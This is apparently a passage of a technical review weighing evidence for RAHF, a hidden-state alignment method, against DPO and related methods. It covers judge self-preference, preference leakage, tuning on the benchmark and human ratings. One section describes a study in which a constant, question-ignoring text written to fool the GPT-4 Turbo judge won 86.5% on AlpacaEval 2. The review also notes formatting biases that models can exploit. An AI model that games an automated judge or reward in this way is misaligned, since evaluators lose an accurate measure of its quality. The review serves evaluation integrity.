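The subtraction probably doesn't remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their baseline counts each pair of outside answers both ways, with each answer as the target, so a preference for length averages out of the baseline. But if the judge's own answers are unusually long, that preference still makes it choose them more often. Some of the 30.7 points may therefore come from a general preference for a style that LongCat happens to write in.

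Mikhailov and colleagues used both human labels and control judges. They calculated how much more often a judge preferred a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six judges from unrelated families. Some of the results, averaged over five criteria, were:

| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Excess preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 |
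| GPT-5 | GPT-4, June 2023 | +11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4, June 2023 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 |

Nine of the twelve combinations in the full set were positive. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety. The rows aren't fully comparable, because the answers from the older GPT-4 and Claude models were in English and the rest were in six other languages. Only one person labeled each pair, though a second reviewed it.

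These results matter for choosing a new AlpacaEval 2 judge because the baseline answers come from GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-5 favors those answers as it favors the June 2023 release, it will lower the scores of all models from other families. GPT-4o-mini might raise them.

Such tastes may have less influence on tasks with a right answer. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade tool calls, which are a model's requests to outside software, and compared the grades with those of a rule-based program. GPT-5.4 showed no overall preference for its own calls. But when grading whether calls were in the right order, it overrated its own by 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, and other models' by at most 0.008. Verma and colleagues found this after the fact, in an experiment designed for another purpose, and couldn't rule out a real bias. Even a finding of no bias would be weak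 evidence about AlpacaEval, where most requests have no single right answer.

### AlpacaEval with three judges

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that judges may favor themselves, but reply that the effect is often smaller than the differences between models. In a preliminary test, they kept GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers and had three different models judge five models on the AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the five, scores 50% with every judge because it meets its own answers. The win rates of the other four were:

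| Judge | Claude 3 Opus (%) | Mistral Large (%) | GPT-4, June 2023 (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

The models rank in the same order with every judge. Claude 3 Opus ranks GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral Large ranks both above itself, so GPT-4 Turbo's first place doesn't depend on judging its own answers.

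The gaps between models are much less stable than their order. Opus leads Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, by 15.1 when Opus is, and by 2.0 when Mistral Large is. Opus and Mistral Large each shifted the gap in their own favor when judging. The order stayed the same because these models differ a lot in quality. RAHF-SCIT's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 1 is less than four points, so a change of judge that caused a similar shift could easily reverse it. But neither of those models is itself the judge, so there is less reason to expect such a large shift.

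The human trial by Hu and colleagues allows a more direct check on AlpacaEval 2's standard judge, GPT-4 Turbo. When it compared Llama 3 70B's answers with its own baseline answers, it gave Llama higher win rates than humans did, whereas a strong preference for its own writing should have made them lower. The gap was about the same when GPT-4 Turbo had written both answers in a pair. The trial was small and could have missed a bias of a few points.

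### GPT-4 as both rater and judge

Direct self-preference can't lead GPT-4 to favor RAHF over DPO or PPO, because GPT-4 wrote none of their answers. The baseline answers in AlpacaEval 1 came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. If GPT-4 favors that model's writing, every tested model is at a disadvantage.

If GPT-4 favours its own writing, this could affect the results indirectly through UltraFeedback, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues trained RAHF and the methods they compared it with. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), the dataset's creators picked four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each instruction. GPT-4 then rated all 255,864 answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *AIR* (2025), an analysis of preference datasets, lists GPT-4 among the models in the pool, so it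 rated some of its own answers. If the creators drew all 17 models equally often, about 24% of the instructions have an answer by GPT-4.

These ratings reflect much of what people like. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested how well it predicted human choices in other datasets. On average, it was more accurate than other open reward models by over 6.3%. A model that learns from GPT-4's ratings should therefore improve by human standards too.

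But the ratings also reflect GPT-4's own preferences, perhaps including a tolerance for disclaimers like the one about blue items. Models trained on the ratings learn both kinds of preference. GPT-4 as the judge then rewards both, whereas a human rater would reward only the improvements that people care about. Supervised training on the preferred answers, DPO, PPO and RAHF all use the same ratings, so this effect can raise all of their scores.

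### How large preference leakage can be

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The three teachers judged the students against each other. For each student, the researchers compared the win rate from its own teacher, w_own, with the one from the rival student's teacher, w_other:

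leakage = (w_own − w_other) / (w_own + w_other)

They averaged this over the two students in a pair. If a student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its leakage is 20%.

The amount depended heavily on what the teacher had supplied. These are the results for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Method | What the teacher supplied | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
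|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The training answers | 18.4 | 28.7 |
| DPO | Choices between two answers | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Examples in the prompt | Four sample answers | −1.1 | −4.2 |

The DPO experiment is the closest to UltraFeedback, because the teacher only chose between answers and the student had first been trained on human-written text. Leakage on AlpacaEval 2 was small in that experiment. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew with the share of training answers the teacher wrote. GPT-4 wrote only a minority of the answers in UltraFeedback, so the supervised experiment exaggerates the problem for that dataset.

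Even in supervised training, leakage between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was only 1.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and all the large values came from pairs that included Gemini. The main experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was closer to what people would choose.

Style seems to account for much of the effect. The judges could hardly tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier picked the right one of three students 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralize their style, leakage between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. These results fit the idea that judges respond to familiar text without recognizing its source.

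Using a different release of the teacher model as the judge does not fully remove leakage. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the original teachers as judges, leakage on AlpacaEval 2 was still 7.6%. The GPT-4 that rated UltraFeedback in 2023 and the GPT-4 Turbo that judges AlpacaEval 2 are related in much the same way.

### When leakage would change the order

If GPT-4's preferences raise RAHF's and DPO's scores equally, both scores are too high but their order is right. The order would be wrong only if RAHF's extra gain were larger than its lead. That is conceivable because RAHF increases the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, which includes whatever GPT-4 rewarded, even where people don't share its preferences. But DPO also increases this contrast, and nobody has measured leakage for a hidden-state method.

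RAHF-SCIT's odds of winning on AlpacaEval 1 are 1.36 times DPO's. If DPO's leakage is 2.7%, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, RAHF's would have to be about 10% to explain the whole lead. That is nearly four times DPO's figure but well below the 18.4% for supervised training on the judge's own answers, so leakage could explain the lead. This estimate is rough because it relies on results from other models and judges, and a true value twice or half as high wouldn't be surprising.

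Leakage can explain only a small part of the gap with PPO. PPO never imitated the preferred answers, so it may have picked up less of GPT-4's style. But RAHF-SCIT's odds of winning are 8.6 times PPO's, and even leakage of 18.4% corresponds to a factor of only about 2.1.

A direct test would be to run RAHF and DPO twice, once on GPT-4's ratings and once on an unrelated model's ratings of the same answers, and have both raters judge all four resulting models. If RAHF's lead were larger whenever the rater and the judge were the same model, leakage would explain part of that lead.

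The problem is more serious when the competing models learned from different raters. Llama-2-Chat 7B scored 16 points below RAHF-SCIT on AlpacaEval 1, but Meta trained it on human preferences, while GPT-4's preferences played a larger part in RAHF's training. GPT-4 may therefore favour RAHF as a judge, so the gap is poor evidence that hidden-state training beats RLHF.

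## Tuning to the benchmark, and constant answers that score highly

A team can also raise its win rate by using the judge's scores during development. It might try several settings and keep the one that scores best, or have a model write several answers to each instruction and submit only the most promising. At the extreme, someone could write a text solely to win. Trying several settings is ordinary practice and close to AlpacaEval's original purpose. Dubois and colleagues explain that it began as a metric for developing the Alpaca model and only later became a leaderboard. Its 805 instructions are public, so a team can choose its settings on the same instructions used for its final score.

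### RAHF's sensitivity to its settings

RAHF's developers have to choose how far to move the hidden states (the multiplier α) and at which layers. Liu and colleagues report AlpacaEval 1 win rates for five combinations of the two:

| Strength and layers | RAHF-Dual (%) | RAHF-SCIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 5, layers 10 to 20 (main results) | 86.98 | 87.44 |
| α = 1, layers 10 to 20 | 73.74 | 70.28 |
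| α = 10, layers 10 to 20 | 70.67 | 67.50 |
| α = 5, layers 2 to 12 | 58.32 | 62.40 |
| α = 5, layers 20 to 30 | 26.93 | 76.25 |

DPO scored 83.68%, so each variant beats it with only one of the five combinations. RAHF-SCIT's win rate varies by 20 points depending on the strength and by 25 depending on the layers, while its lead over DPO is less than four points.

The group may have picked the winning combination without looking at AlpacaEval. The paper says that RAHF-SCIT's settings follow earlier work on representation engineering by Zou and colleagues, and it presents the other rows as a later check. The strength and the layers taken from that work each turned out to be the best of three options. If every option had been equally likely to win, that would happen one time in nine. But there were good reasons to expect a moderate strength and middle layers to work best, so this is only weak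 evidence of tuning.

RAHF-Dual's settings can't all come from the same source. In the last stage of training, it uses about one thirtieth of RAHF-SCIT's learning rate, five times as many steps, and only the first 64 tokens of each answer. Liu and colleagues say they set the 64-token limit because later tokens reduced performance. They presumably tried using more tokens, but they don't say which test got worse. If it was AlpacaEval, they chose the limit using the test itself.

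On the six tests with fixed answers, RAHF-SCIT averages 57.72% with α at 10, slightly more than the 57.27% it gets with α at 5. A team that tuned on those tests would have picked 10 instead of 5, which gives an AlpacaEval win rate of 67.50%, below that of plain supervised training. If too large a shift in the hidden states damaged the model, the damage must be mostly limited to open-ended writing, since the average fixed-answer score went up.

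Luck in choosing among settings would explain little of RAHF's lead. If a team tested five equally good settings on AlpacaEval 1, each with a standard error of 1.17 points, the best would beat the average by about 1.4 points by chance, and by less if the models tended to win on the same instructions. The differences in the table are far larger, so the chosen combination really is better than the other four. But the table covers only strengths of 1, 5 and 10, so we don't know whether RAHF would still beat DPO at 4 or 6.

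Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with the same setup, and RAHF-Dual still came out ahead. Its odds of winning were 1.3 times DPO's on Llama and 1.5 times DPO's on Mistral, so the settings don't seem to suit only Llama. They also had a colleague who didn't know the method run its code, and they report "almost identical" results without giving figures. Neither check shows whether the comparison was fair to DPO.

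### Whether DPO had a comparable search

Liu and colleagues list a single DPO configuration (β = 0.1, a learning rate of 2e-5 and three epochs) and report no hyperparameter search. If RAHF ran near its best settings and DPO didn't, RAHF could score higher even if the two methods perform equally well at their best settings.

Another paper's results suggest that DPO may have had room to improve. A smaller β lets the model move further from its reference copy, because the gap between chosen and rejected answers has to grow larger before the loss levels off. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) used the DPO loss to train an extra layer in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With β at 0.1, the value used in the RAHF study, the model had an LC win rate of 3.82% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 5.89 on MT-Bench. With β at 0.01, its win rate was 10.53% and its MT-Bench score was 6.44. Lowering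 β roughly tripled the model's odds of winning, whereas RAHF-SCIT's odds are only 1.36 times DPO's.

The DPO learning rate may also have been low. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tried five learning rates for DPO on Mistral-7B, also with a low-rank adapter, and selected 1e-4. The lowest rate it tried was 2e-5. These experiments used other models and, at least in the Mistral case, other data, so they don't establish the best settings for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback. Three passes through the data would also partly compensate for a low rate. DPO did beat supervised training by ten points, so the run was not a failure, but four more points would erase RAHF-SCIT's lead.

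Many reported advantages shrink when each method gets an equal hyperparameter search. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven related methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On a summarization task, seven of the eight had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. The eighth, ASFT, reached 87.2%, and 43.4 points of that came from adding and tuning a β that the original method lacked. On AlpacaEval 2, the same change raised LC win rate by 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

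Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, all the methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO". That is a little too strong, since SimPO and ORPO scored slightly higher than DPO on Arena-Hard with an 8-billion-parameter model. On that model, the four methods that compare a chosen answer with a rejected one, including DPO, still beat the four that raise or lower each answer's probability separately. RAHF's lead could therefore also remain after tuning, but Gorbatovski and colleagues tested no hidden-state methods. They also chose each method's settings by its best benchmark scores, which makes the comparison fairer but somewhat inflates all the scores.

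### How ReFT chose its settings

*ReFT* separated tuning from testing more carefully. It chose the settings for its hidden-state method on an older model, LLaMA-7B, trained on the Alpaca data, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It then applied them to Llama-2-7B trained on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as the judge. The stated aim was to prevent "test-set hill-climbing", which means repeatedly adjusting a method to raise its test score.

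The search covered how many tokens and which layers to edit, the size of the edit, and ordinary training settings such as the number of passes over the training data. Trying every combination of the listed options would have required training 5,760 models. Searching even a small part of that range could fit the settings quite closely to a benchmark, so it matters that the model, training data and judge all changed before the final test.

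The separation is incomplete, though, because the team scored its trial models with AlpacaEval 1 too, and the paper doesn't mention using other test instructions. The settings may therefore suit AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 probably also favor many of the same features in answers. The protocol guards against fitting one judge's quirks on one model, but not against fitting AlpacaEval itself.

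The competing methods did not go through the same search, because their scores came from an earlier paper. The ReFT team itself calls for benchmarks that give each method the same computing power or time for tuning and forbid any selection on the test set. For RAHF and DPO, that would mean trying the same number of settings for each, choosing among them on instructions outside AlpacaEval, and running AlpacaEval once at the end.

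### Picking the best of 16 answers

A developer can also select among a model's answers without changing the model. According to Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024), the company's Mistral model reached second place on AlpacaEval 2 in January 2024, behind GPT-4 Turbo. It had been through three rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, a ranking model called PairRM sorted them, and DPO trained the model on the top and bottom answers.

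Snorkel AI used PairRM again for the leaderboard. The model's raw win rate was 30.22% with one answer per instruction and 34.86% when PairRM picked from 16 answers to each instruction.

The entry later fell eight places under length control, as the company had expected. It had found that AlpacaEval and PairRM both favored longer answers, so its model had learned to write at length, and it had asked the maintainers to adjust for length.

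The drop came from the length of the answers, and selection by itself doesn't have to cause one. Another entry in the leaderboard data from Dubois and colleagues, Samba-CoE-v0.2, appears both with and without selection:

| Entry | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samba, standard | 1,469 | 21.8 | 27.6 |
| Samba, best of 16 | 1,578 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
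| Snorkel, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

Selection raised Samba's raw win rate by 5.2 points and its LC win rate by 3.9, so most of the gain remained after correcting for length. Some of it may reflect better answers, and a user who generated 16 answers and ranked them with a model could get the same benefit. But the gain comes from the whole system, so it would be a mistake to credit it to DPO.

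RAHF's lead didn't come from this kind of selection, because Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding for every method. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, so it produces one fixed answer to each instruction.

Formatting is a subtler way to raise a judge's score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, human raters and leading preference models are all strongly biased toward features such as lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that language models can exploit these biases to rank higher on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. An answer formatted this way may still be useful to the person who asked.

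### One answer to every question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Zheng, Pang and colleagues, a different group from the one that created MT-Bench, tested "null models" that return the same text whatever the instruction. One such text, unrelated to any of the questions and written specifically to mislead the judge, had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard at the time.

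Although it addresses none of the questions, the constant answer also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, higher than any real model in the paper's comparison. That score covers only the first turn, and GPT-4 Turbo judged it instead of the usual GPT-4, so it isn't strictly comparable with published MT-Bench scores.

Length control made the result worse by raising the score because the text was short. The raw win rate was 76.9%, almost ten points below the LC win rate. The regression's protection against truncated answers couldn't help, because the judge already preferred the text.

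Constant answers that used ordinary persuasion, with claims to be accurate, relevant and complete, received win rates below 1% from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge could evidently detect an irrelevant answer that contained only self-praise.

### What follows for honestly trained models

A text that answers no question can win 86.5% of the time, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee useful answers. The close match between GPT-4's win rates and those from human judges doesn't contradict this, because it was measured on models that were all answering the question, not on entries designed to deceive the judge.

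It would take much more evidence to conclude that RAHF or DPO gained their scores in the same way. Neither method used the AlpacaEval judge during training. GPT-4 had already rated the UltraFeedback answers, which were ordinary attempts to follow instructions. The self-praising answers failed, which is also evidence against the idea that a model could accidentally succeed this way by becoming a little more flattering. Zheng, Pang and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly a proof of concept, but warn that a determined cheater could produce text that is harder to notice.

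The evidence about RAHF's answers supports the same conclusion. The example answers that Liu and colleagues printed respond to the prompts, and human raters preferred RAHF's answers to DPO's more often than the reverse. In addition, the constant-answer experiment used AlpacaEval 2, while RAHF's scores come from AlpacaEval 1.

A method would deserve more suspicion if it used the benchmark's own judge as its reward during training, because training could find the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. Publishing the answers would expose the crudest cases, since anyone who read a handful would notice the same irrelevant text each time. But the answers wouldn't show that a team had tried five settings for its own method and only one for DPO. To catch that, readers need a record of every configuration the team tried and the scores it used to choose among them.

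## Repeating the comparison with other judges and with human raters

RAHF's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 1 is based on GPT-4's judgments alone. If the lead depends on preferences particular to GPT-4, it should shrink when another model or a person compares the answers. Liu and colleagues didn't try a second judge model, but they asked six volunteers to compare RAHF with DPO. The best evidence from other judge models concerns RE-Control, a different hidden-state method that two teams have tested against DPO.

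### How RE-Control works

*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed RE-Control, a way to align a model without changing its weights. At each token, the method predicts how good the finished answer will be, then adjusts the hidden state to raise that prediction before the model picks its next token.

The predictions come from a value function V, a small neural network that reads the last layer's hidden state. To train it, Kong and colleagues had the language model answer the training prompts and had a reward model score each finished answer. The training target for the hidden state s_t at token t is

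V(s_t) → r, if the answer ends at token t

V(s_t) → V(s_{t+1}), otherwise

where r is the reward. At first only the final states have an informative target. Over many passes the information spreads backward, until V can estimate the reward from the first few tokens of an answer.

While the model writes, RE-Control starts with an edit u of zero and repeats this step a fixed number of times:

u → u + α × ∇V(s_t + u)

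The gradient ∇V points in the direction that increases the predicted reward fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The model then computes its next-token probabilities from s_t + u. In one example, given the text "Hacking a bank account", the unedited model continues with "requires" and starts to explain how to do it, while the edited model continues with "is" and describes hacking as illegal and unethical.

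A small α and a limited number of steps keep the edited state close to the original. When Kong and colleagues raised these settings too far, the answers' diversity and coherence scores fell almost to zero.

RAHF trains the network to produce new hidden states in its middle layers, while RE-Control edits only the last layer's hidden states, which the model converts directly into next-token scores. Editing them has the same effect as adding a correction to those scores. Results for RE-Control are therefore only indirect evidence about RAHF.

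### RE-Control with GPT-4 as the judge

Kong and colleagues used two datasets. HH-RLHF is the set of Anthropic dialogues on which Liu and colleagues tuned their base model. Stanford SHP consists of Reddit questions, each with two comments that users rated differently. GPT-4 graded each model's answer and the dataset's preferred answer from 1 to 10. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the model's answer got the higher grade.

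| Model and dataset | Unedited (%) | With a prompt (%) | With a fixed vector (%) | RE-Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 57.6 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 75.6 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 42.3 | 52.3 | 52.6 | 58.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 40.3 | 56.6 | 49.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 56.3 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 71.0 |

RE-Control had the highest win rate in every row, and most of its leads are too large to be due to chance. On SHP, though, a prompt that described the assistant's answers as "helpful, detailed, and polite" brought Vicuna within 1.4 points of it. GPT-4's instructions also listed level of detail as a grading criterion. Longer answers may have helped both the prompt and RE-Control, although the 128-token cap on answers limited any such effect.

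In a smaller comparison with fine-tuning, Kong and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF with PPO and with DPO, using low-rank adapters. The average reward was 6.214 for RE-Control, 6.089 for PPO, 6.048 for DPO and 5.894 for the unedited model. In their June 2024 preprint, they also claim that RE-Control had a higher GPT-4 win rate than PPO and DPO, but they show those win rates only in a bar chart.

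The reward scores favor RE-Control because the reward model that scored the answers also supplied the value function's training targets, and its scores helped determine α and the number of steps. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so its answers could be just as good and still score lower.

DPO was probably undertrained as well. Its learning rate was 1e-6, a hundredth of the rate that *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* selected for DPO on Mistral-7B with the same kind of adapter. The best rate for Vicuna may differ, but probably not by a factor of 100.

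### Pref-CTRL and three judges

A team at the University of Technology Sydney reran RE-Control with its official code and compared it with DPO again. The resulting paper, *Pref-CTRL*, also introduces an extension of the same name. RE-Control's value function learns from one answer at a time. Pref-CTRL adds two terms to the training loss:

margin loss = −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected))

regularizer = (V(generated) − V(preferred))²

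Here V is the value at the end of an answer. The margin loss has the same logistic form as the DPO loss and trains the value function to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The regularizer keeps the value of the model's own answer close to that of the preferred answer, so that the value function doesn't score the model's own answer unrealistically high.

Three judges compared each method's answers with the datasets' preferred answers on 1,000 prompts per dataset. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B; a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's outputs; and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each cell gives Pref-CTRL's win rate first, then DPO's.

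| Dataset and model | Llama judge (%) | DeepSeek judge (%) | GPT-5.1 judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 73.5 / 71.8 | 70.0 / 70.7 | 53.7 / 56.3 |
| SHP, Hermes3-8B | 80.4 / 83.5 | 76.4 / 79.1 | 61.4 / 65.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 82.9 / 85.1 | 85.6 / 89.0 | 74.6 / 81.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes3-8B | 85.7 / 86.8 | 84.3 / 78.7 | 73.6 / 75.8 |

DPO leads in 10 of the 12 comparisons, including all four judged by GPT-5.1. The 12 comparisons carry less information than 12 separate experiments would, because they come from the same four pairs of models judged three times each, and two of the judges are closely related.

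The choice of judge changed the win rates much more than the ranking. On SHP, GPT-5.1 gave win rates 13 to 20 points lower than the other two judges. Pref-CTRL on Vicuna beat the Reddit comments nearly three times out of four according to the Llama judge, but barely more than half the time according to GPT-5.1. The three judges that Dubois and colleagues tried on AlpacaEval likewise agreed on the order of the models but not on the gaps between them.

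Pref-CTRL's one clear win, by 5.6 points, came from the DeepSeek judge on HH-RLHF with Hermes3-8B. That judge also gave RE-Control 84.0%, but it gave about 79% to picking the best of several sampled answers and 79.9% to CAST, another method that edits hidden states. The other two judges scored these methods almost equally, and both rated CAST slightly above Pref-CTRL. The DeepSeek judge seems to reward some feature of answers written with a value function that doesn't affect the other judges' scores. If it had been the only judge, the paper would have reported a convincing win over DPO on that model.

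### Whether Pref-CTRL "matches" DPO

The paper's conclusion that Pref-CTRL "matches the performance of a strong fine-tuned baseline such as DPO" is too generous. DPO is ahead by an average of 1.8 points over the 12 comparisons, which many readers would call a match. But with GPT-5.1, the average gap is 4.0 points, with a standard error of roughly one point, and the gap reaches 6.6 points for Vicuna on HH-RLHF.

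The Sydney team published no significance test against DPO. Its tests appear to compare Pref-CTRL with RE-Control, and the team marks even a lead of 0.2 points as significant. That lead is two prompts out of 1,000, which could hardly pass an ordinary test unless the two methods got the same result on nearly every other prompt.

Elsewhere, *Pref-CTRL* claims more modestly that its models come close to DPO, which it calls "a remarkable result for a test-time approach", meaning one that leaves the weights unchanged. This is a better argument, because a developer can keep one model and switch between value functions for different purposes, and training a value function doesn't require computing gradients through the whole language model.

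How remarkable the result is depends on how well the unedited models would have scored, but the results table omits unedited Vicuna and Hermes. If unedited Hermes would have scored 80% with the Llama judge on HH-RLHF, DPO gained 6.8 points and Pref-CTRL gained 5.7, which is most of DPO's gain. If it would have scored 85%, the gains were 1.8 and 0.7, so Pref-CTRL achieved less than half of DPO's gain. Kong and colleagues reported scores for their unedited models, but with a different judge and shorter answers.

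The savings are also smaller than they may sound. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports that RE-Control collected its SHP training data from 349,000 prompts, which takes storage and time. The value function in Pref-CTRL has about 34 million weights, more than a low-rank adapter like the DPO baseline's usually has on a model of this size. Pref-CTRL also needs 100 gradient steps for every token the model generates. In the RE-Control experiments, 30 steps per token raised the time to answer the HH-RLHF test prompts with Vicuna from 0.60 to 0.85 hours. Kong and colleagues themselves recommend fine-tuning for users who need fast responses.

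Answer length could affect these results in either direction. The judges had the same instruction to consider level of detail, and the paper gives no average lengths. DPO made answers longer in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, so some of its lead over Pref-CTRL could come from length bias. The token limit was also higher this time, at 256, which left more room for that bias.

### The reward model as scorer

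The three judges and the reward model disagree about which method is better. Both value functions in the Sydney experiments learned from UltraRM, a reward model by Cui and colleagues, and UltraRM also supplied the average reward scores. The results for Vicuna on HH-RLHF, where a higher (less negative) reward is better, were:

| Method | Average reward | Llama judge (%) | DeepSeek judge (%) | GPT-5.1 judge (%) |
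|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −5.591 | 85.1 | 89.0 | 81.2 |
| RE-Control | −5.408 | 81.9 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| Pref-CTRL | −5.288 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 74.6 |

DPO ranks last on reward but first with every judge. The most likely explanation is that the two hidden-state methods learned to produce what UltraRM scores highly, including features that don't help with the judges. On SHP, DPO had the higher reward with both models, so training on the scorer's own ratings isn't always enough of an advantage to change the order.

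Kong and colleagues used this same combination of model and dataset to compare RE-Control with fine-tuning, and reported that RE-Control had a higher reward and win rate than DPO. The Sydney experiment reproduced the higher reward, even with a different reward model, but not the higher win rate. Its DPO learning rate was five times as high, which may have strengthened DPO. The longer answers and extra gradient steps could also have mattered, so the reversal can't be attributed to the change of judge alone. Across all four combinations, DPO beat the rerun version of RE-Control in 11 of 12 comparisons.

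### Human ratings of RAHF and DPO

The human ratings of RAHF are more favorable to hidden-state training. Liu and colleagues recruited six volunteers, who each compared 100 pairs of answers. For each pair, the volunteer saw the question and two answers labeled A and B, then chose the more helpful, truthful and harmless answer or marked the two as similar.

| Comparison | RAHF preferred | Similar | Other method preferred |
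|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-SCIT and DPO | 41 | 38 | 21 |
| RAHF-Dual and DPO | 35 | 43 | 22 |
| RAHF-SCIT and HIR | 79 | 19 | 2 |
| RAHF-Dual and HIR | 74 | 21 | 5 |
| RAHF-SCIT and PPO | 88 | 11 | 1 |
| RAHF-Dual and PPO | 88 | 9 | 3 |

The paper gives these figures as proportions. With six volunteers, 100 comparisons each and six rows, they are most naturally counts out of 100.

A sign test shows whether the preference over DPO could be chance. It ignores ties and treats every other comparison as a coin flip if the raters have no real preference. RAHF-SCIT won 41 of 62 such comparisons. The probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

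p = 2 × [C(62, 41) + C(62, 42) + … + C(62, 62)] / 2⁶² = 0.015

where C(62, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 62 comparisons RAHF-SCIT wins. This is significant at the usual 5% level, and it remains so if the threshold is halved because the team tested two variants. RAHF-Dual won 35 of 57, which gives p = 0.11 and is not significant. That doesn't show that the raters liked RAHF-Dual less than RAHF-SCIT. Their shares of the untied votes, 61% and 66%, are well within chance of each other.

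Human raters' direct comparison of RAHF-SCIT with DPO is the strongest evidence that RAHF improves on DPO, because neither GPT-4's preferences nor AlpacaEval 1's old baseline answers could affect the raters' choices. If RAHF had merely learned more of what GPT-4 likes and people don't, its lead should have shrunk with human raters. Instead, RAHF-SCIT won 1.95 times as often as it lost, whereas its odds of winning on AlpacaEval 1 were 1.36 times DPO's. The human figure is imprecise enough to be compatible with a true value of 1.36, but it gives no sign that GPT-4 exaggerated the lead.

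The volunteers also strongly preferred RAHF to PPO, by a larger margin than they preferred it to HIR. The methods come in the same order on AlpacaEval 1 (RAHF, HIR, PPO), but PPO scored above HIR on MT-Bench. The votes are further evidence that this PPO model was poor.

### How far six raters can be trusted

With 600 comparisons spread over six rows, it appears that no two volunteers rated the same pair. Liu and colleagues don't report agreement between raters, which would be impossible to calculate with that design, or explain how they divided the comparisons among the volunteers. If each volunteer took one row, the result for RAHF-SCIT against DPO reflects one person's taste, and the sign test shows only that this person's preference was consistent. If all six shared each row, the result is more general, but it still depends on about 17 comparisons per person.

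The volunteers' preference for longer answers could also have helped RAHF. If they favored the longer answer 62% of the time, as in AlpacaEval's human data, and RAHF-SCIT's answer was longer in every pair, it would have won about 62% of the untied votes, close to the actual 66%. If its answer was longer in only 70% of the pairs, it would have won 55%. Length could therefore explain most of the human preference only if RAHF-SCIT nearly always wrote more than DPO.

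The volunteers' question also combined three qualities, so their choices don't show which one RAHF improved. Two automatic tests that use no judge provide partial evidence. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favors true answers over common misconceptions, RAHF-SCIT scored 52.3%, RAHF-Dual 52.1% and DPO 50.5%. These gaps are too small to support a firm conclusion. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognize harmful statements, RAHF-SCIT scored 67.5%, DPO 59.3% and RAHF-Dual 50.9%. RAHF-SCIT may have an advantage there, but RAHF-Dual does not, and recognizing a harmful statement is different from giving a harmless answer.

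### Later work on RAHF

No outside team seems to have published a repeat of RAHF's comparison with DPO. The Mistral-7B experiment and the rerun by a colleague both came from Liu and colleagues' own paper. Later researchers cite RAHF more often than they test it. Kong and colleagues describe it as "notably more complex" than their method because it needs two rounds of fine-tuning, and they leave it out of their experiments. The Sydney team lists it as related work but doesn't run it.

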